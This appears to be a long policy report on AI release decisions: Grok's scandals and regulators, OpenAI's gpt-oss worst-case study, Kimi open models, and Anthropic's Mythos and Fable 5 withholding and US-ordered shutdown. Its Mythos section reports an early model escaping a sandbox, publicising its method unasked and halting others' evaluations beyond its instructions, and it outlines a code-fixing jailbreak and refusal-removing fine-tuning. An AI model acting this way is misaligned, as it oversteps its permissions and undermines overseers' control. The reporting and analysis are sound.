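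The antisemitic posts are a harder case. They expressed opinions, which other people could see and answer, but they also singled people out by their surnames. A company that doesn't want to restrict opinions still has to decide when an insult to a group becomes a threat or a libel against a particular person. It can make that judgement narrowly, without training the model to avoid every subject that might offend.

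### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Other authorities opened investigations, most of which have moved slowly.

| Authority | Action | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Opened an investigation into X in January 2026 | Now deciding whether X broke the law; no provisional finding as of October |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | Opened a formal investigation into Grok | Ongoing at the end of October |
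| European Commission | Opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January | Still open in early December |
| Oregon and Virginia, US | Sued on 23 November | Unresolved |

Ofcom could investigate the pictures on X but not their creation in Grok's separate app, because of a gap in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Ofcom still persuaded xAI to restrict the app. Regulators therefore got some of what they wanted long before they reached a decision, though users in countries with less persistent regulators may not benefit.

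The EU's case concerns what X did before it released the tool. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess and reduce the risks of its service. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission will examine whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. If the Commission enforces this duty, platforms would have to assess a chatbot's risks before adding it. The Commission's €120m fine on X in late 2025 was for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US government backed X's attempt to have that fine annulled.

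The EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day later, though that is too soon to judge the ban. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones, but the new rule does cover small tools that aren't attached to a large platform.

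The US states of Oregon and Virginia both say that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court agrees, a company could not escape liability just by disclosing that its safeguards are weak. In its complaint, Virginia calls Grok's safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The company says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse.

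### Did customers punish xAI?

There is little sign that the scandals hurt xAI commercially. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200m. On 6 January 2026, while the sexualised pictures were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20bn. Its investors had probably agreed terms before the scandal grew, so the deal shows only that the July episode hadn't put them off. The same day, X's head of product said that engagement had just reached a record, though he didn't mention the pictures. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk praised the growth in users.

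*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $177m in the first quarter of 2026, after rising by $365m in all of 2025. Some people may have subscribed to get past the paywall on images, but the figures don't show how many. Advertising sales fell by $100m in the same quarter. SpaceX blamed changes to its advertising tools, although advertisers also had an obvious reason to stay away from X. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that businesses have been slow to adopt Grok. This may reflect Grok's reputation or simply its rivals' head start.

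The clearest cost is the $530m or so that SpaceX set aside for probable losses in litigation, partly over Grok's images, according to the same Particle.news report. That is three times the quarter's rise in subscription revenue.

Users and advertisers may leave a chatbot if its opinions offend them. They are much less likely to leave because it injures someone else, particularly when some users are asking for the injury. The women in the altered photographs may not be subscribers, so they have to rely on a court or a regulator. SpaceX told investors in April 2026 that it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

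## gpt-oss: releasing a model that cannot be recalled

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI could all repair their chatbots after release because the models ran on computers they controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair the copies people download or see what people ask them to do. OpenAI accepted these limits in August 2025 when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, after studying how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one.

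The developer of a closed model can use the next update to fix whatever its tests missed, so the test results need to hold only until then. Results for an open model need to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even against tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Two delays and a release

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that rivalled the ones OpenAI was selling. Soon afterwards, in a reply to Reddit users that the blogger Willison preserved, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. Altman added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the top priority.

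OpenAI planned to release its open model that June. Altman first postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. He wrote in a post that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). His colleague Aidan Clark also said that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

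The safety delay lasted about three weeks. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller on a machine with 16GB of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI gave up little commercially because it kept its best models closed, as *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) pointed out. OpenAI presented the release as a way to have the world build on American AI "based on democratic values".

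### Building the worst case

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of how a model will behave after strangers retrain it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the usual way to deal with this problem had been "to ignore [it]".

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1m, who could improve an existing model but not build one from scratch. Training the first version removed almost all refusals, with little or no loss of general ability.

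They then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open Chinese models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3). The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the threshold at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
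|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Three points worse | Not compared |
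| Attacking a simulated network unaided | Neither succeeded | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, whereas the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Most of its failures on those tests came from general problems, such as running out of time or stopping too early, which more hacking practice did little to fix.

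Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly extend what people could already do in biology, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered model did not reach High. The comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the Chinese models, because the researchers didn't give those models the same malicious training. But they also used fairly simple tools, and a later attacker may have better ones.

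The study measured ability, which is only one part of a calculated risk. It did not estimate how likely an attack was, how many people one might hurt or how much good the model would do.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. For instance, it added training data on faulty lab procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

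METR's review was useful but narrow. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI ruled out any recommendation that would take more than 14 working days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

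METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI would not reveal its internal thresholds for High, which it said it had fixed in advance. Without them, the comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on finding errors in lab procedures. A model slightly worse than o3 may therefore have been quite close to the threshold, and outsiders couldn't tell how close.

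METR notes that OpenAI's threat model also excluded a plausible route to harm. A biology start-up might spend heavily on improving gpt-oss for honest research, then publish the new version, which others could misuse.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's finding on marginal risk depended on its timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out partway through the study. SecureBio had found the altered gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model when the study began. Once OpenAI added the two new models to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out, so its marginal risk had fallen even though its capabilities had not changed.

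Suppose a model scoring 70 on some test could help a novice make a pathogen, and the best open model scores 50. Every developer releases weights only if the new model scores at most five points higher than the best open model. Four releases, possibly all from the same company, could then raise the best open model's score from 50 to 70, and the developer could truthfully claim each time that it had added little.

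Nobody can withdraw an open model, so the baseline for comparison only rises. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. In the example, a fixed ceiling just below 70 would block the fourth release, but it would work only if other developers respected it too, which they couldn't do if one company kept it secret.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

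Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, in October. In August Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro.

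Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what free models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* report the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
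|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By this measure, the cuts worked as a marginal-risk argument requires. K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model at exploiting flaws, but the cuts put it just behind DeepSeek's. However, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored K3.1 Pro at 64% on its own index of cyber ability and DeepSeek's model at 57%. The same release adds nothing on one test and sets a new record on another, so a developer that chooses its own test can easily choose one that makes its model look less risky.

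The jump from 33.3% to 81% between two Moonshot models matters more than either ranking. Moonshot attributed it to better general coding data, and Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the growth of dangerous abilities but doesn't stop it. OpenAI had found a similar limit with gpt-oss. It roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's training, yet the model did as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict.

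### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was probably six months behind the best closed models, and at least four. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, thought it matched the best public models of early 2026 at coding, which implies a similar gap. Both made their assessments within a few days of the model's release.

K3.1 Pro seems to have narrowed the gap more on some tasks than on others. It came fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a ranking of how agents performed in real users' sessions, it came 13th, though first among open models. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 38.1% on scientific programming, against Astra's 68.1%. Developers can also train for popular tests, which Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares to take-home exams.

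The gap in hacking ability is just as uneven across benchmarks. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro came within three percentage points of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. On another, Astra solved twice as many tasks as K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot's results cited by ITHome.

If open models trail by six months, a company that restricts a dangerous ability gives the public about six months to prepare. That time is valuable when people can use it to repair vulnerable software. It is much less valuable against a danger that nobody can patch, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen, unless governments use it to build other defences.

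### Do open models make restrictions pointless?

In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, the software developer Bochinski (2026) found K3 as good as Claude for his ordinary coding. He complained that American restrictions constrain only American customers, since anyone else can use a Chinese model that doesn't refuse the work. According to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the business scholar Ethan Mollick thought K3 might lead the US government to question whether it should slow American companies down with reviews before release.

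Bochinski is right about tasks that open models already do well. If an open model will find a flaw in a piece of code, Claude's refusal mainly annoys the programmer who wanted to fix it. But his argument doesn't extend to tasks that only the strongest closed models can do. thezvi mocks extending it that far as "release the bigger genie with unlimited wishes".

Some control remains possible over the largest open models. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. Most people will use it through a company that hosts it, and the host can monitor requests or close accounts. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still act at the right chokepoints after a developer has lost control. Hosts are a plausible chokepoint, but a well-funded criminal group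 or a hostile state could run its own copy, and smaller models such as gpt-oss-20b don't need a host.

Open models also put pressure on prices. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude's top model. The saving per task can be smaller, because K3 uses a lot of tokens. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites an average of $0.94 per task for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro is a third cheaper per token than K3.

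Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. OpenRouter's figures cover only its own customers. But if cheap open models take business from OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies will lose more sales for each month of extra testing and have less profit to pay for it. The US government was considering requiring firms to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted that use.

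### The case for openness

Open weights let researchers repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same version of a model and publish the result without asking the developer's permission. METR had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its review, but anyone could test gpt-oss itself after 5 August. But most developers that publish weights keep the training data secret, so outsiders can study what a model does more easily than how it came to do it.

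Some users need a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off. OpenAI argues that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on OpenAI's test of health conversations. A clinic that keeps its own copy also won't lose the model if a company changes its prices or a government suspends a product. Criminals can keep copies too, so OpenAI can't take the model away from them either.

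The argument about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. If only three or four companies can offer the best AI, they can decide who uses it, for what and at what price, and governments can pressure all of them at once. Moonshot says it published K3.1 Pro partly to spread the means of cyber defence "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". Attackers get the same tool, and they need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed. But when a developer offers a restricted model to selected defenders first, small companies and poorer countries may be left out.

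Developers on both sides of this argument have commercial motives. Ball warned that a world dominated by open models would be "full AI communism", but his employer sells closed ones. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it ran short of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computers and spread the model further. Moonshot still wants a share of the proceeds. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20m a year must sign a separate agreement.

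Most of these benefits don't require a developer to release a model with its most dangerous capabilities. A clinic doesn't need a model that can write exploits, and a researcher can learn a great deal from a year-old model. Defenders are the exception, because they may need to be as good as attackers at finding flaws. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open release could amplify AI's safety problems and said the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities.

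## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: withheld by the company, then halted by the government

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few dozen organisations. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, and Anthropic wanted to give people who defend software a head start over people who attack it. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with heavy safeguards. Three days later an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for every customer worldwide.

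| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's newest models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's own staff |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations, some of which had started earlier |
| 2 June | The same partners, with about 150 more due to join |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers, for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5) |
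| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |

### What Mythos Preview could do

Nearly all software contains flaws, and some let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. Few people have the skill to find serious flaws and write exploits for them, which has protected much badly written software.

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

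Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into an attack that could read and copy a secret. In earlier work, Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had written a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed, and the test left out some of a real browser's protections.

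Anthropic had an interest in making its model look impressive, so independent results count for more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model on expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested a month later, completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also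 completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts.

The simulated networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could successfully attack a well-defended one. In other outside testing described in the system card, the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The danger was therefore greatest for organisations that are slow to install updates, and Anthropic was unlikely to choose those as partners.

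Rivals were close behind. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

### Why Anthropic withheld it

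Anthropic reasoned that other companies would soon build models with the same abilities and might release them without safeguards, so defenders would be better off if they could find and repair their worst flaws first. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that would let ordinary programmers use Mythos Preview while stopping criminals. Such safeguards are difficult to build because someone looking for a flaw to fix behaves much like someone looking for a flaw to exploit. Anthropic had no plan to release the model generally, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

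Anthropic's safety policy would have allowed it to put Mythos Preview on general sale. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In applying that policy, Anthropic had considered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and the automation of AI research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but badly on the policy, which didn't cover the hazard that most worried the company.

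The developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The blogger thezvi went further in *Claude Mythos #2*, calling all the alternatives "vastly worse".

Others suspected a sales technique. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", and whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer the model to the public. AISI's results are good evidence against the first suspicion because they show that the abilities were real, but they don't show whether Anthropic had enough computing power. A shortage would have been a reason to limit access even to a harmless model, and Anthropic may have been concerned about both safety and capacity.

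### What the defenders found

Anthropic's restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100m of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Its classifiers monitored partners' use of the model but didn't block their requests, because defenders needed abilities that a classifier would normally block.

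By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain.

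| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them.

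Of the model's reports that people checked, nine in ten described real flaws. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Even if all 75 patches came after 7 April, maintainers were fixing fewer than 12 of these flaws a week. At that rate, they would need more than six years to fix the roughly 3,900 that Anthropic expected its scan to find.

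The pace of repairs should improve. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and much of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches. Still, a few months of delay could never have been enough to repair everything, so the value of the delay depended on maintainers fixing the worst flaws first.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 reported, or 6%. It also estimated that less than 1% of everything Glasswing had discovered had been repaired. That estimate is too low because it divides the patches from Anthropic's open-source scan by the 10,000 flaws that partners found, without counting the repairs that partners such as Mozilla have been making to their own products.

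Big Technology also asked who gains when companies that already dominate the industry get the best model. Those companies' customers benefit to some extent, because Windows users, for example, are safer if Microsoft repairs the software. But a small hospital outside the programme could not use the model to check its own network. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of water, power and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

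### What Anthropic gave up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct on safety, accused Anthropic of caring mainly about reaching superintelligence first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X with a list of nine decisions that had cost the company business. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the first was to delay the public release of Mythos. Anthropic had trained a model of that class by February but did not let the public use one until June, when its safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the four-month delay.

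Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the company's motives. The estimate is vague, and Amodei made it while defending the company, a month before its shares began trading. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the lead was. But AISI found that the hacking abilities of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were improving quickly, so some loss is likely.

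Investors did not seem to mind the delay, valuing Anthropic at $965bn in May while it was still withholding the model (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the earlier worked model, a company with a rival releases at once. Anthropic instead waited four months to prevent attacks it might never have had to pay for. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain the wait on its own, though goodwill from governments and large customers may have repaid part of the cost.

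### The case against delaying release

The AI Futures Notes post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such delays may do more harm than good. It comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about runaway AI development. The post points out that companies use a new model internally to help build the next one. If AI eventually does all of this research, the model inside the company will shape its successor's goals. If that model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people at the top, its successor may be good enough at deception to pass a safety test, and the company will be under great pressure to release something so useful, so a check just before public release would come too late.

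Delay also widens the gap between the company's best model and the best one the public can use. According to the post, this gap leaves society less time to understand and respond to new abilities, gives the company more power over everyone else, and prevents outside researchers from studying the newest systems. Giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a full release. The post therefore advises companies not to delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

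Events inside Anthropic support the worry about internal use. The company let its staff use Mythos widely from 24 February, after a 24-hour review that was the first of its kind there. The system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations too. Such incidents were rare, and the severe ones all involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training, but a rule about public release would not have prevented any of them.

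The claim that delay keeps the public uninformed fits Mythos less well. Anyone could read the system card from 7 April, which ran to 244 pages according to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. AISI also published its tests, and thezvi noted that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk. But people could not try the model themselves, which made it easier to dismiss the warnings as marketing.

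AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run. But it considers the risk of a catastrophe from Mythos-level models quite low, and expects society to be better prepared over several years if new abilities arrive gradually. It suggests that the biggest downside of releasing a model may be that it helps rivals' AI research, which could bring dangerous systems sooner.

The post gives too little weight to harms that fall short of a global catastrophe. An attack that closed a city's hospitals for a week could kill people, and preventing it would be worth some delay. Releasing Mythos in February would have given many more defenders a tool for finding flaws, but there were too few people to repair them. More reports would not have helped volunteers who were already asking for fewer, while attackers could have exploited the flaws they found without needing a maintainer.

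A delay of a few months therefore seems justified for a model whose main danger was hacking. A delay without an end date would be much harder to defend, especially if the company used the time to extend its lead. The post's advice to also slow internal use is sound. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in November 2026, when it announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable.

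### Fable 5 goes on sale and off again

In its post of 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable 5. It had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and British and American officials had helped to test them, so the work had clearly begun before 2 June. But it is hard to see how the safeguards could have been too weak on 2 June and strong enough a week later unless the work was finished very suddenly. The critic Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door".

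Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. On Fable 5, classifiers block requests that could help someone find or exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round the safeguards. A minor one will probably unblock only requests within this harmless margin, whereas a universal one would unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

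Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. As Anthropic describes it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. The government learned of their report, and at 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to restrict both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

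The department used export controls, rules that keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Its order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A French engineer in Chicago, for example, may have an American address, employer and bank card. Anthropic could be sure of complying only if it cut off all users, including Americans.

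*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality. A company with such controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order, though it would probably have to require identity documents from millions of people first.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while a foreign engineer at a water company might need Mythos 5 to repair its software. Anthropic's own programme bases access on people's work instead. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels, depending on what they need to do.

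### Was the danger new?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

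Anthropic then tested other models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon found was close to zero. An American order also could not keep foreigners from using Kimi K2.7.

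These tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, not the most that a skilled attacker could get with a better version of the technique, which is what a government would want to know. A cautious official might reasonably have halted the model while someone investigated that, especially since Anthropic had spent months warning about what such models could do.

But Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US government had also helped test Fable 5 before its release. Either those tests missed something that officials considered serious, or the officials who issued the order gave them little weight.

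### What changed before the model came back

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained an improved classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. If programmers sent ten million requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra one in 200, it would interrupt 50,000 more harmless tasks every day. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, which the company says could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. If Anthropic is right about that, the extra interruptions give very little added protection.

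Along with the new classifier, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
- It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

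Anthropic did not describe these as conditions for lifting the order, and some extended work it was already doing. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic also began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two, but it might score high on the third, since it apparently took little more than a request to fix some code. The overall result would depend on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic had not yet explained. If they were simply added up, a jailbreak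 that gives attackers nothing new might still score high enough to require action.

### An order without published reasons

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also began as a limited preview, at the government's request. AI Futures Notes lists it beside Fable 5 as a public release that the government had restricted. A request is even harder for outsiders to examine than an order. A company can challenge an order in court, but once it agrees to a request, there may be nothing to challenge. It may also have agreed only because it expected an order to follow.

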